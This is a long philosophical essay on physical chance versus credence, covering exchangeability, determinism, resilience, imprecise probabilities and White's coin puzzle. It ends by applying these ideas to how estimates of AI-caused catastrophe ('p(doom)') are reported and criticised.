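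A slight suspicion that the tosses follow a pattern is enough to break exchangeability. If Ana starts with 1% credence that the coin strictly alternates, beginning with heads, and 99% credence that it is fair, she should be 99.99% confident after those 20 tosses that it alternates.

As a repair, Schwarz suggests that a person can divide her credence between a list of simple patterns and everything else, with only the second part exchangeable. She then reasons as if either a pattern or an unknown chance were producing the results. The theorem also has versions for weaker symmetries. If a machine has two buttons, for example, Ana might ignore the order of each button's results but distinguish between the buttons.

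Even the weaker symmetry needs a justification. One is that Ana has no evidence that distinguishes one toss from another. She may believe that the coin has no memory, that nobody is changing it between tosses, and that people toss it in much the same way each time. Someone who rejects physical chances can hold all these beliefs, since they are about coins and people. This seems a good answer for coins, although a believer in propensities would say that holding such beliefs amounts to thinking that the setup has a stable chance.

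Schwarz's other answer is about memory. There are about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences of 50 tosses, far too many for a brain to store a separate credence in each. With a convenient form of μ, two numbers are enough to store the credences in all of them, and learning a result only means adding 1 to one of the two. Schwarz conjectures that brains use something like this method, which would explain why chances seem so real to us. If this is right, it explains why people have exchangeable credences, but it doesn't show that they ought to.

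### Why people come to agree

People who study the same coin usually end up with similar opinions about its chance of landing heads. The obvious explanation is that this chance exists and they are all discovering it.

De Finetti's followers explain the agreement between people's credences without assuming a physical chance. Suppose Ana starts with a uniform distribution over the coin's long-run frequency of heads, and Ben starts as if he had updated Haldane's improper prior on two heads in ten tosses. Their credences in heads are 50% and 20%. If the coin then lands heads on 700 of 1,000 tosses, Ana's credence rises to 70.0% and Ben's to 69.5%. They end up close because they saw the same results, both treated the order of the tosses as irrelevant, and neither had ruled out frequencies near 0.7.

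This explains why Ana and Ben agree, but not why the next thousand tosses also produce about 700 heads. Their credences lead them to expect that result, but their expectations don't affect the coin. The explanation must lie in the coin's shape and in how people toss it. De Finetti's followers can accept that and still deny that there is a chance in addition to these physical facts.

Radioactive decay is harder to explain without physical chances, because there may be no hidden shape or motion behind it. In GRW, a version of quantum mechanics, chance is a basic part of the laws. Herrmann accepts that anyone who gives some credence to such a theory should not rule out physical chances. But other versions, including Hugh Everett's and David Bohm's, are deterministic, so quantum physics does not settle whether physical chances exist either.

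Schwarz raises a difficulty for people who treat chance as a basic feature of the world. If a creator set a dial to fix a coin's chance of heads, and then separately decided how every toss would land, any results would be compatible with any setting other than 0 or 1. It is then a mystery why the results should be evidence about the setting. On de Finetti's view there is no mystery, because learning about *p* is just a way of describing how credences about some tosses affect credences about others. A defender of propensities would answer that the dial makes some results more probable than others, which is true but assumes the link between chance and credence that needed explaining.

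A problem with de Finetti's strict view is that it implies that radium atoms have no half-life, or at least that no statement about their half-life is true. If we say instead that the half-life depends on a person's credences, the same atoms could have different half-lives for two scientists with different priors.

Schwarz therefore proposes a milder version, in which people really do have credences about chances, but these reduce to their credences about results. A scientist with such credences can consistently say that radium's half-life would be the same whatever anybody thought about it. Schwarz also suggests calling the wildest priors irrational, so that a scientist who arrives at an absurd half-life has made a mistake. This view keeps nearly everything people ordinarily say about chances and gives up only the idea that chances are an extra ingredient of the world.

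### If the laws settle the toss

A world is deterministic if its laws, together with its complete state at one time, settle everything that happens afterwards. The philosopher Emery describes a common intuition about such worlds. If it is already settled that one horse will win the Kentucky Derby, it seems wrong to say that another horse has a 1/2 chance of winning.

David Lewis agreed. In a 1986 passage quoted in *Chance and Context* (Handfield and Wilson, 2014), he wrote that a toss whose chance of heads is 0 or 1 can't also have a 50% chance of heads. The argument starts from his view that the chance of an event is the credence a reasonable person would have in it, given the complete history of the world so far and the truth about how chances depend on history. In a deterministic world, the history and the laws together determine whether the coin will land heads or tails. A reasonable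 person who knew them would therefore have credence 1 or 0 in heads, so the chance of heads must also be 1 or 0.

If Lewis is right, every probability between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world is a credence. Ben's coin would then have a chance of 0 or 1 on each toss, and his 50% confidence would come entirely from not knowing which. He and Ana should still make different predictions about repeated trials, because Ana's presses all share one unknown chance, while each of Ben's tosses has its own. Ben's situation is like Ana's would be if someone wired a new machine for every press.

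Lewis thought that the actual world was probably not deterministic, but indeterminism may not give coin tosses chances far from 0 and 1. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow describes a machine built by the statistician Persi Diaconis and colleagues that controls a toss so precisely that the coin lands with the same side up as when it started. The machine would not work if quantum effects could often change how a coin in flight lands. So once the coin has left Ben's thumb, its chance of heads is probably close to 0 or 1, whether or not the basic laws are deterministic.

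### The mind projection fallacy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that people who believe in physical probabilities mistake their own ignorance for a feature of nature, an error he called the mind projection fallacy. He pointed out that a practised person can make a coin land as she likes, so the coin alone has no probability of heads.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known example in a 2008 essay. You know that a coin is biased, but not in which direction or by how much. Someone who thinks probability is a property of the coin will say that the probability of heads is not 0.5. Yudkowsky says it is 0.5, because you have no reason to favour either side and the uncertainty is in your mind.

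If "probability" means credence, Yudkowsky is right, and Ana's 50% confidence in the lamp is a similar case. But a person who denies that the probability is 0.5 may be making a true statement about the chance. The example depends on this, because "the coin is biased" is a claim about the coin. It can't mean only that the next toss will land either heads or tails, since that is equally true of a fair coin.

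Gallow makes a related point about casinos. A casino that used a loaded die could not defend itself by saying that nobody knew the die was loaded. Whether the die is fair depends on how its mass is distributed, not on what anyone knows. So even in a deterministic world, there seems to be something physical to be uncertain about besides the result of the next throw. Several philosophers have tried to say what it is.

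### Chances as patterns

*The Third Way on Objective Probability* (Hoefer 2007) replies to Lewis using Lewis's own definition of admissible evidence. In a deterministic world, the full history and the laws together imply the result of a coin toss, not just its chance, so they are as inadmissible as a film of the coin landing. The Principal Principle therefore gives no reason to think that the chance must match the credence of someone who knows the full history and the laws.

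Lewis could answer that the history bears on the result by making its chance 1 or 0. Whether it does depends on what a chance is, which is the point in dispute. So neither the argument that chance and determinism are incompatible nor the reply to it settles whether they are.

Hoefer thinks chances are patterns in actual events. In a photograph of a grey wall, every grain is black or white, but any large patch may be about 40% white. The greyness is real even if something determined the colour of every grain. Similarly, every coin toss in history landed heads or tails for some reason, but the results have a stable, random-looking pattern, which makes the chance of heads 1/2. The chance can differ slightly from the actual frequency because it comes from a simple model that fits the pattern well.

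A chance of this kind belongs to a type of setup, such as a normal toss of a fair coin, so it doesn't change when the coin lands. Hoefer says that yesterday's toss still has a 1/2 chance of heads, even though he now knows it landed tails.

Handfield and Wilson point out that this account, like frequentism, has trouble with events that happen only once. If Ana's machine burns out after one press and nobody ever builds another like it, there may be no pattern of presses to determine a chance. They also object that the account prevents chances from being intrinsic to the setup.

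### Chances relative to what people could know

Handfield and Wilson trace Lewis's conclusion to his assumption that every detail of the past is admissible, however hard to discover. If we count only some of the facts as admissible, we get a different chance. A single event can therefore have several chances, each relative to a different body of facts.

Suppose someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals four face up, two of which are aces. The chance that the next card is an ace is 2/48, or about 4%, relative to the cards that the players can see. It is 0 or 1 relative to the full order of the pack. Handfield and Wilson think the context determines which of these people mean by "the chance". The relevant facts are those that somebody could find out by the methods that count in that context, which in a card game do not include looking through the pack.

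Jonathan Schaffer objected that such chances would lead people to make bets they know they will lose. A player who knew that the next card was a king would be foolish to be 4% confident of an ace. Handfield and Wilson reply that the more detailed chance always takes priority for anyone who knows it. The two chances can't justify conflicting degrees of belief, because the detailed one is the other conditionalized on the extra facts.

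This view limits how unknown a chance can be. Handfield and Wilson accept that an event may have a chance that we don't know, but they think it is inconsistent to say that it has a chance that we *couldn't* know. That is awkward for events such as the origin of life. If nobody could ever work out how probable it was on the young Earth, it would seem more natural to say that the chance is unknowable than that there isn't one.

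### The roulette wheel

Neither account explains why so many different people get close to 50% for a fair coin or a roulette wheel. The mathematician Henri Poincaré found an explanation, now known as the method of arbitrary functions, which Gallow sets out in detail.

Suppose a roulette wheel has 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red, and friction slows it by 20 degrees per second every second. If it starts at a speed of *V* degrees per second, it turns through *V*²/40 degrees before it stops. At 400 degrees per second it turns 4,000 degrees, and at 400.5 it turns about 4,010, which is one pocket further. Around these speeds, each increase of about half a degree per second in the starting speed switches the winning colour between black and red.

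Suppose Ana thinks the speed could be anything from 350 to 450, while Ben thinks the faster speeds are more probable. Across this range, the outcome changes pocket 200 times, and half of those changes are to black. Ana and Ben should both be very close to 50% confident of black, although they disagree about the speed. If the maker had secretly made each black pocket 12 degrees wide and each red one 8 degrees, the same opinions about the speed should make them both about 60% confident. The wheel's construction therefore fixes this number almost regardless of what people think about the spin, and someone who has not measured the pockets can be uncertain what the number is.

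But "almost" allows exceptions, such as someone who has all her credence on the narrow bands of speed that lead to black and is therefore certain of black. Poincaré's method turns probabilities for speeds into probabilities for colours, so it needs some probabilities to start with. If these are chances, we have not explained chance in a deterministic world, and if they are one person's credences, the result is only another of that person's credences.

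The philosopher Chloé de Canson makes a similar criticism. De Canson distinguishes three senses in which a probability might be objective, and argues that the method cannot show that a system's dynamics make its probabilities objective in any of them. This seems right if the dynamics alone must make the probabilities objective, because the wheel's dynamics don't rule out strange opinions about its speed. But the method still shows that a wide range of opinions lead to the same answer.

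Gallow accepts that something has to rule out the strange opinions, and argues that they are unreasonable. He defines the chance of black as the credence that would be reasonable for someone who knew how the wheel works but had no evidence about this particular spin. Without such evidence, Gallow thinks, it would be unreasonable to treat two almost identical speeds very differently. Given some assumptions about rationality, a version of the Principal Principle follows. These chances are both physical and epistemic, because they depend on the wheel and on what it is reasonable to believe. Someone who is unsure of a chance may therefore be unsure about how the wheel works or about what it is reasonable to believe.

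On Gallow's account, one event can also have more than one chance. For example, a slot machine generates each result from the one before, starting from a number called the seed. Relative to how the machine works, the chance that it pays out on the 300th pull is 1/1,000. But the casino's owners chose the seed by rolling a die to pick one of six numbers, exactly one of which leads to a payout on that pull, so the chance relative to the die roll is 1/6.

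A person who knows all this should be 1/6 confident of a payout. Gallow explains that the fact about the six numbers is inadmissible evidence for the chance of 1/1,000, because it gives information about the seed, but admissible for the chance of 1/6. Anyone who asks for "the" unknown chance of a payout must therefore say which process they mean.

### Which unknown chances survive

Suppose Ana has a bent coin and doesn't know how strongly it favours heads. In a deterministic world, the views differ over what she is uncertain about, and over whether a fair coin that has already landed out of sight still has a 50% chance of heads:

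| View | What Ana doesn't know about the bent coin | Chance of heads for the covered fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Which tosses have a chance of 0 and which have a chance of 1 | 0 or 1 |
| De Finetti, strict version | How future tosses will land | No physical chance |
| Hoefer | Which pattern the results of such tosses fit | 50% |
| Handfield and Wilson | The chance relative to facts that people could find out | 50% if looking doesn't count as a way to find out |
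| Gallow | How the coin's shape turns speeds and spins into results, or what it is reasonable to believe about them | 50%, relative to how coins work |

If the world is deterministic, Lewis's view is the hardest to fit with ordinary talk, because "this coin has an unknown chance of heads, probably about 0.7" would always be false. But a person who accepts the view can still say that the coin is bent, that about 70% of tosses will probably land heads, and that her credence in heads is 0.7. De Finetti's followers can say the same, and those who hold the milder version of his view can also call the 0.7 a chance. On the other three views, the original statement can be true, once it is clear what kind of toss the speaker means.

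The origin of life is a harder case. If the world is deterministic, Lewis's view implies that each young planet has a chance of life of exactly 0 or 1, depending on its precise condition, so a figure like one in a million can't be the chance for any of them. On Hoefer's view, a planet has such a chance only if enough similar planets have existed to form a pattern. On Gallow's view, a planet could have such a chance because of how chemistry works, even if it were the only planet of its kind.

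Ana's credence that life begins on at least one of a billion planets is 52% whether or not there are physical chances. She reached that figure by spreading her credence over twelve orders of magnitude of *p* and treating the planets as exchangeable. If there are no physical chances, the same spread can represent her credences about how common life would be in a very long series of planets.

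## What a single probability leaves out

Ana's 52% is an average over a wide spread of possible chances, and very different spreads can have the same average. For some purposes the average is all she needs.

Suppose Ana can bet on the lamp machine whose chance of light is either 0.001 or 0.999. She wins $1 if the next press produces light and loses $1 if it doesn't. She is 50% confident of light, so the bet has an expected value of $0 for her, as would the same bet on a fair coin. For one bet on fixed terms, with no opportunity to learn anything first, only the expected chance matters.

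### The value of watching one trial

Now suppose Ana can watch one trial before choosing which side to bet on in the next. Watching the fair coin doesn't help her, so she should pay nothing to do it. With the machine, she should bet that the next press will have the same result as the one she watched. Her credence that it will is 0.998, so the bet is worth $0.998 − $0.002, or about $0.996, and she should be willing to pay up to that much to watch the machine once.

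When the expected chance is 0.5, the value of watching one trial before a $1 bet is four times the variance of the chance. After one success, the credence in another is E[*p*²]/0.5, which equals 0.5 + 2Var(*p*). Subtracting the credence in a failure gives the expected gain from betting on success, 4Var(*p*). Betting on failure after a failure has the same expected gain.

| What Ana knows | Credence in success | Credence after one success | Value of watching one trial |
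|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 |
| An unfamiliar coin landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses (uniform prior) | 0.5 | 0.505 | $0.01 |
| The chance is 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 | $0.04 |
| Nothing about the coin (uniform prior) | 0.5 | 0.667 | $0.33 |
| The chance is 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.998 | $0.996 |

A test has value only if some result would give Ana a reason to act differently, so watching the machine a second time before the bet would not help her. If she has seen one light, she will bet on light. A second light would leave that bet unchanged, and a dark press would return her probability of light to 50%, where she has no reason to prefer either side.

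The spread also matters for repeated bets. Suppose Ana commits now to betting $1 on success in each of 100 trials. Her average gain is zero with either device. She has only about a 0.1% chance of losing more than $30 with the coin, but she should be about 50% confident of losing nearly $100 with the machine. If she can switch sides after the first trial, she can expect to win about $99 from the machine but still nothing from the coin.

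### Weight of evidence and resilience

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. It compares a fair coin, a coin with a suspected bias towards an unknown side, and an unspecified process whose outcomes somebody has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". The answer for heads is 50% in all three cases. Similarly, a doctor can answer "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of studies have examined, and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has proposed. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

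That is a good defence of stating a number. But someone deciding whether to pay for a test needs to ask for information the number leaves out, and it helps to know what that information is.

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but "something seems to have increased in either case" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). He called this the weight of an argument, which a single probability leaves out. It is now often called the weight of evidence, though Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's term because lawyers use "weight of evidence" to mean the balance of the evidence for and against guilt.

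Ana is 50% confident that an unfamiliar coin will land heads. If it then lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, she is still 50% confident that the next toss will land heads, but she has learned about the coin's chance of heads. With a uniform prior, her credence that this chance lies between 0.45 and 0.55 rises from 10% to over 99%. Karl Popper thought that such cases raised a paradox, because her unchanged confidence in heads seems to imply that the tosses were irrelevant.

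More evidence doesn't always make an opinion more stable. If the lamp machine lights on one press and stays dark on the next, Ana has seen two presses, but her credence in each wiring is back to exactly 0.5. Someone 99.9% confident of the good wiring would fall to 50% after a single dark press, and their opinion would then be much less stable despite the added evidence.

A credence is resilient to the degree that it would stay the same if more evidence came in. Lewis observed that uncertainty about an outcome is resilient when it rests on certainty about the chance. Ben's 50% for his fair coin doesn't change after one toss, while Ana's 50% for the machine changes by almost 50 percentage points after one press. She can't predict the direction, because she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 99.8% or 0.2%, which average to her current 50%.

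A credence can be resilient to one kind of evidence and not to another. No number of earlier tosses would change Ben's credence about the next one, but a high-speed film of the coin in flight might. A claim about resilience should therefore specify the evidence, such as another toss or five more hours of research.

### A penny and life on Mars

Jaynes illustrated the difference with a penny and Mars. After examining a penny and finding it honest, he would give heads a probability of 1/2. He would also give a probability of about 1/2 to the proposition that there was once life on Mars. Five tails in a row wouldn't change his answer about the penny, but one new fact about Mars might completely change his answer about life there.

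To represent this, Jaynes introduced a set of unusual propositions called A_p, one for each number *p* from 0 to 1. A_p stipulates that the probability of A is *p* regardless of what else one learns:

P(A given A_p and E) = *p*, whatever the further evidence E.

A person's credences in these propositions form the A_p distribution, and its average is their credence in A. For the penny, the distribution is a single spike at 0.5. For life on Mars, it is spread widely around the same average.

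Critics object that this is just an ordinary layered model with a new name. Statisticians routinely treat a coin's chance of heads as an unknown quantity, put a distribution over it, and calculate the probability of each toss's outcome given that chance. The hypothesis that the chance equals *p* then serves the same purpose as A_p.

For the penny, the critics are right. A_p is a chance hypothesis, and Jaynes's formula is close to the Principal Principle. It also needs a similar restriction on the evidence E, because if E includes the fact that the penny landed heads, the probability of heads is 1.

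Defenders reply that Jaynes's idea also applies to propositions that aren't part of a series of trials, such as the proposition that there is life on Mars. A person could forget the details of her evidence and remember only the distribution, which would show how readily new evidence should change her degree of belief.

But *p* is harder to interpret in this case. It makes more sense as the credence she would reach after some specified investigation, such as ten more missions to Mars, than as the chance that Mars had life. The A_p distribution then describes in detail how resilient her credence is. Mars either had life or did not, so the chance is now 0 or 1. If *p* were that chance, everyone who was 50% confident about any settled matter would have the same distribution, with equal spikes at 0 and 1, however stable their opinion.

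### Credences without exact values

Some philosophers think that limited evidence calls for a different kind of credence, not just a note about how stable that credence is. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* quotes an opponent, James Joyce, who holds that the proper response to incomplete evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all".

In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing seems to justify a credence of 0.44 that the next object will be toothpaste, rather than 0.21 or 0.78.

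On Joyce's view, a set of probability functions represents a person's opinion. Philosophers often compare the set to a committee, with each function as a member. If every member gives toothpaste a probability above 0.5, the person is more confident than not that toothpaste is next. If the members disagree, she has no settled view. A person with such a set has an imprecise credence, usually written as an interval. If she knows a coin is fair, every member gives heads 0.5, but if she knows nothing about the coin, their values might cover the whole interval [0, 1].

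Imprecise credences could explain a common pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences by expected winnings, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. If credences can be imprecise, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 while blue has a range from 0 to 2/3, so someone might prefer the bets whose probabilities she knows. Resilience can't explain the pattern if people care only about expected winnings, because it doesn't change the expected winnings of a single bet. Another possible explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that people may suspect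 that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

Someone with imprecise credences can miss a guaranteed profit. In Elga's main argument, Ana is offered two bets on a proposition, one straight after the other. On the first, she loses $10 if the proposition is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second reverses these payoffs, so taking both guarantees her $5. If her credence is [0.1, 0.8], each bet is unfavourable on some probabilities in that range, so she may turn down both. A person with a precise credence would always want at least one, because the first is favourable below 0.6 and the second above 0.4. A defender of imprecise credences can reply that Ana should consider the two bets together if she knows that both are coming.

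Someone who accepts imprecise credences can still be exactly 50% confident of an event whose chance is 0 or 1. In an example of Joyce's, a fair coin toss decides whether someone will draw a ball from an all-blue urn or an all-red one. Joyce says the credence in blue should be precisely 0.5, although the toss has already made the chance of blue 0 or 1. If a coin toss had decided the lamp machine's wiring, Ana's credence in light should likewise be precisely 0.5. Joyce's answer would differ only if Ana had no idea how the technician had chosen.

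### GREEN and MYSTERY

Rinard (2013) argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that a complete lack of evidence can't justify a credence of [0, 1]. Ana knows that an urn called GREEN contains only green marbles, but she knows nothing about the colours in another urn, called MYSTERY. She should clearly be more confident of drawing a green marble from GREEN than from MYSTERY.

On the committee model, this means that every member must assign a higher probability to drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY. The probability for GREEN is 1, so no member can assign 1 for MYSTERY, and the interval can't be [0, 1]. Leaving out only the endpoints isn't enough, because Ana should also be more confident of drawing green from an urn with 999,999 green marbles and one white one than from MYSTERY. This rules out every value for MYSTERY from 0.999999 upwards.

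The widest intervals also make learning impossible in some cases. Suppose Ana knows that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth are, and her credence in "all green" is [0, 1]. Each green marble she draws and replaces multiplies every member's odds on "all green" by ten. However many she draws, some members started with odds so low that their probability for "all green" is still low. As Rinard points out, even four billion green marbles in a row would leave the interval at [0, 1].

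A narrower interval removes this problem. If Ana starts with the interval [0.1, 0.9], four green marbles move it to about [0.9991, 0.99999]. According to BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, precise and imprecise Bayesians generally behave alike in the long run.

But starting at 0.1 rather than 0.05 needs a justification. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, points out that defenders of imprecision make the same complaint about exact credences. If evidence about toothpaste is too vague to support a credence of 0.44, it is also too vague to support [0.2, 0.8] over [0.2, 0.80001]. Carr proposes that a person can keep a precise credence while being uncertain which credence her evidence supports.

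Rinard instead reinterprets the interval. Saying that Ana's credence lies in [0.00001, 0.99999] rules out the numbers outside it but makes no claim about those inside. Several intervals can then be accurate, some more informative than others. This is a sensible way to describe an opinion that isn't sharp, although it doesn't determine which bets to accept.

### White's coin puzzle

The philosopher Roger White offers a puzzle for imprecise credences. Ana has no idea whether some proposition is true, such as that one medieval French king reigned before another. A friend who knows the answer writes the proposition on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with the proposition showing.

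Before the toss, Ana's credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Suppose her credence in the proposition was [0, 1]. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the proposition is true, so her credences in the two must match. But seeing the painted side seems to give her no information about French kings or about whether the coin landed heads. If neither credence should have changed, [0, 1] would have to equal 0.5. White concludes that her credence in the proposition should have been 0.5 from the start.

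The calculation is easier to follow with a precise credence. Suppose Ana was 80% confident of the proposition. The coin had a 50% chance of showing the proposition whether it was true or false, so she should still be 80% confident of it. But she should now be 80% confident of heads too, up from 50%. The side showing is therefore evidence about heads for anyone whose confidence in the proposition isn't 50%.

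Each member of Ana's committee reasons this way from a different starting point, so her credence in heads widens from 0.5 to [0, 1]. Philosophers call this dilation. It follows from the model, but it is odd that Ana knows before she looks that looking will make her lose her precise credence, because the same thing would happen whichever side showed.

White adds that a person with a dilated credence would refuse to pay a third of a dollar for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. Over a long series of such games, each with a new proposition, she would turn down a profit, because half the tosses land heads.

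Lingamneni (2014) replies in *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle* that whether Ana should buy a ticket depends on who offers it and when. If a seller offers one after every toss, Ana should buy them all. But a seller who knows some French history could offer tickets only when the statement showing is probably false, and then far fewer than half would win. Once a statement is showing, Ana has to consider both the share of heads among all tosses and the unknown share of heads among tosses like this one.

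This is good advice about betting, but a person with precise credences can follow it too, since an offer to bet from someone who may know the answer is evidence. The advice also doesn't explain why Ana should lose her opinion about the coin when nobody is offering her a bet.

### The humble cosmologist

A precise average can be troubling when the evidence is poor. In one thought experiment, a journalist asks a cosmologist how probable it is that our universe is a computer simulation whose makers will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea. Pressed for numbers, he gives 1% credence to a chance between 10^-100 and 10^-99, another 1% to the next tenfold range, and so on up to 1. The journalist then publishes the average, about 1 in 230, in a headline as the cosmologist's prediction of the chance of shutdown.

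The journalist's arithmetic is right. If credence is spread evenly over *k* powers of ten up to 1, the expected chance is almost exactly 1/(*k* ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.303. With 100 powers of ten, this is 1 in 230. The top power of ten, between 0.1 and 1, contributes 90% of this expected chance, though the cosmologist gave it only 1% credence. He objects that his median is 10^-50, meaning he thinks the chance is as likely to be below that figure as above it.

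Suppose someone could press a button that would certainly prevent a shutdown but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. If only survival matters, an expected shutdown chance of 1 in 230 implies that they should press it. The inventor of the example would refuse. On this view, averaging gives too much importance to dangers that nobody can disprove. Astronomers have evidence that the risk of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about one in a million per century, yet averaging gives a far higher probability to a danger for which there is no evidence. The inventor doesn't claim to have a solution, but remains suspicious of single numbers for such risks.

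A common reply is that the prior is at fault, not the averaging. The cosmologist meant to express ignorance, but a 1% credence that the chance is above 10% is a substantial opinion. The result also depends on a lower limit that he made up. If he had started at 10^-1000, his expected chance would have been about 1 in 2,300, and he should have left the button alone. The decision changes at a lower limit of around 10^-434, and he has no reason to choose a limit above that figure rather than below it.

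This reply seems right about a single decision. If the cosmologist really had those credences, he would have no good reason to ignore the 1%. His refusal to press the button suggests instead that he never had them. But the reply doesn't supply a different prior for him to use.

Keeping the whole spread also lets him learn from evidence. Suppose his numbers were about the chance of a shutdown in any one year. A constant annual risk of 1 in 230, his average, would make it practically impossible for the universe to have lasted 13.8 billion years. But about 90% of his spread was on chances low enough to make survival likely, so testing only the average would be a mistake. If he conditionalizes on survival, the high values drop out and his expected annual chance falls to about 1 in 3 trillion. Whether he may count survival as evidence is disputed, just as it is for the existence of life on Earth,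 because nobody could observe a universe that had already been shut down.

### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

The same issues arise with estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". The cosmologist's inventor gives a simplified example in which Harriet is unsure which of three accounts of AI is right:

| Harriet's hypothesis | Credence | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
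|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself without limit and becomes hostile | 5% | Almost 100% | 5% |
| AI becomes powerful slowly, with warnings that lead to safeguards | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| AI is mostly hype | 25% | One in a trillion | Almost 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.7% |

Harriet's 5.7% comes mostly from a hypothesis that she thinks is probably false. Another person might say 5.7% because he is sure the chance is about 5.7%. They would agree about a single bet, but news that AI can't improve itself quickly would change Harriet's estimate far more than his.

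*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers alongside probability. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. "Plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The gap between them represents ignorance.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and three are hidden. The Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because four sides might. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

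These numbers can show where people disagree. In one study of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, a group of concerned forecasters gave a probability of 0.25 and a group of sceptics gave 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics think there is strong evidence against extinction and the concerned group thinks that almost nothing is known. Lohn therefore recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

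Those questions are useful, but the method has problems. Lohn converts the answers to a probability by dividing the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it, so an expert with very weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would have to give it a probability of 1. Combining experts' answers is also difficult. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and otherwise ignorant, their combined Belief is 0.32. If they are instead certain of safety for the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined Belief is 0.042 under one popular rule and 0.03 under another. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

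Belief and Plausibility also leave out the shape of the spread. If Ana knows nothing about how the technician chose the wiring, the Belief that the lamp will light is 0.001 and the Plausibility is 0.999. She would get the same two numbers if the chance could be anything from 0.001 to 0.999. But with an even spread over that range, seeing the lamp light once would raise her credence that it will light again to only about 0.67.

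Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a government should be able to justify its reasons to the people it restricts, and that nobody can justify these probabilities, though they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. Forecasters of extinction caused by AI have no similar past cases and no reliable theory, so they have to rely on their own judgement.

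Those judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. A good record on ordinary questions may not help much with such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never states one below 1%. Detecting this flaw would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

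In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that people can't avoid such judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a claim about how probable a catastrophe is under different policies. Stating a number makes the claim clearer and lets others see how it changes. In the reply's example, one person gives extinction a probability of one in a million and another gives it 10%. A huge cyberattack using AI might raise the first person's estimate a lot but barely change the second's, because the second person already expected such attacks.

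Probabilities also limit these changes. In the example, the sceptic thinks that the attack has a 1% probability and, after it happens, raises their credence in extinction from one in a million to one in a thousand. By Bayes' theorem, an event with a probability of 1% can multiply a credence by at most 100, so the sceptic can't consistently go above one in 10,000. This mistake would have been much harder to notice if the sceptic had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and then "unlikely".

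Refusing to give a probability doesn't remove the judgement behind a policy, but a probability alone gives a government very little to justify the policy with. According to Lohn, the researchers who studied concerned and sceptical forecasters have since written that alternatives to single probabilities deserve more weight.

### How to report an uncertain chance

A more useful report would give the main hypotheses about the chance, the credence in each, and the evidence that would change those credences. It should also state whether the credences come from data, a theory or personal judgement.

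Harriet could give her table along with her total of 5.7%. She could add that news of poor security at weapons laboratories might double the chance of catastrophe under her middle hypothesis, which would raise her total to 6.4%. If she thought a long slowdown in AI progress was five times as probable under her other two hypotheses as under rapid self-improvement, seeing one would lower her total to about 1.8%. Someone who disagreed could then ask whether a slowdown would be such strong evidence.

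The cosmologist could report a 1% credence that the chance of a shutdown is above 10%, and explain that this possibility accounts for 90% of his 1 in 230. If asked why he chose 1%, he would probably have to admit that he had no reason.
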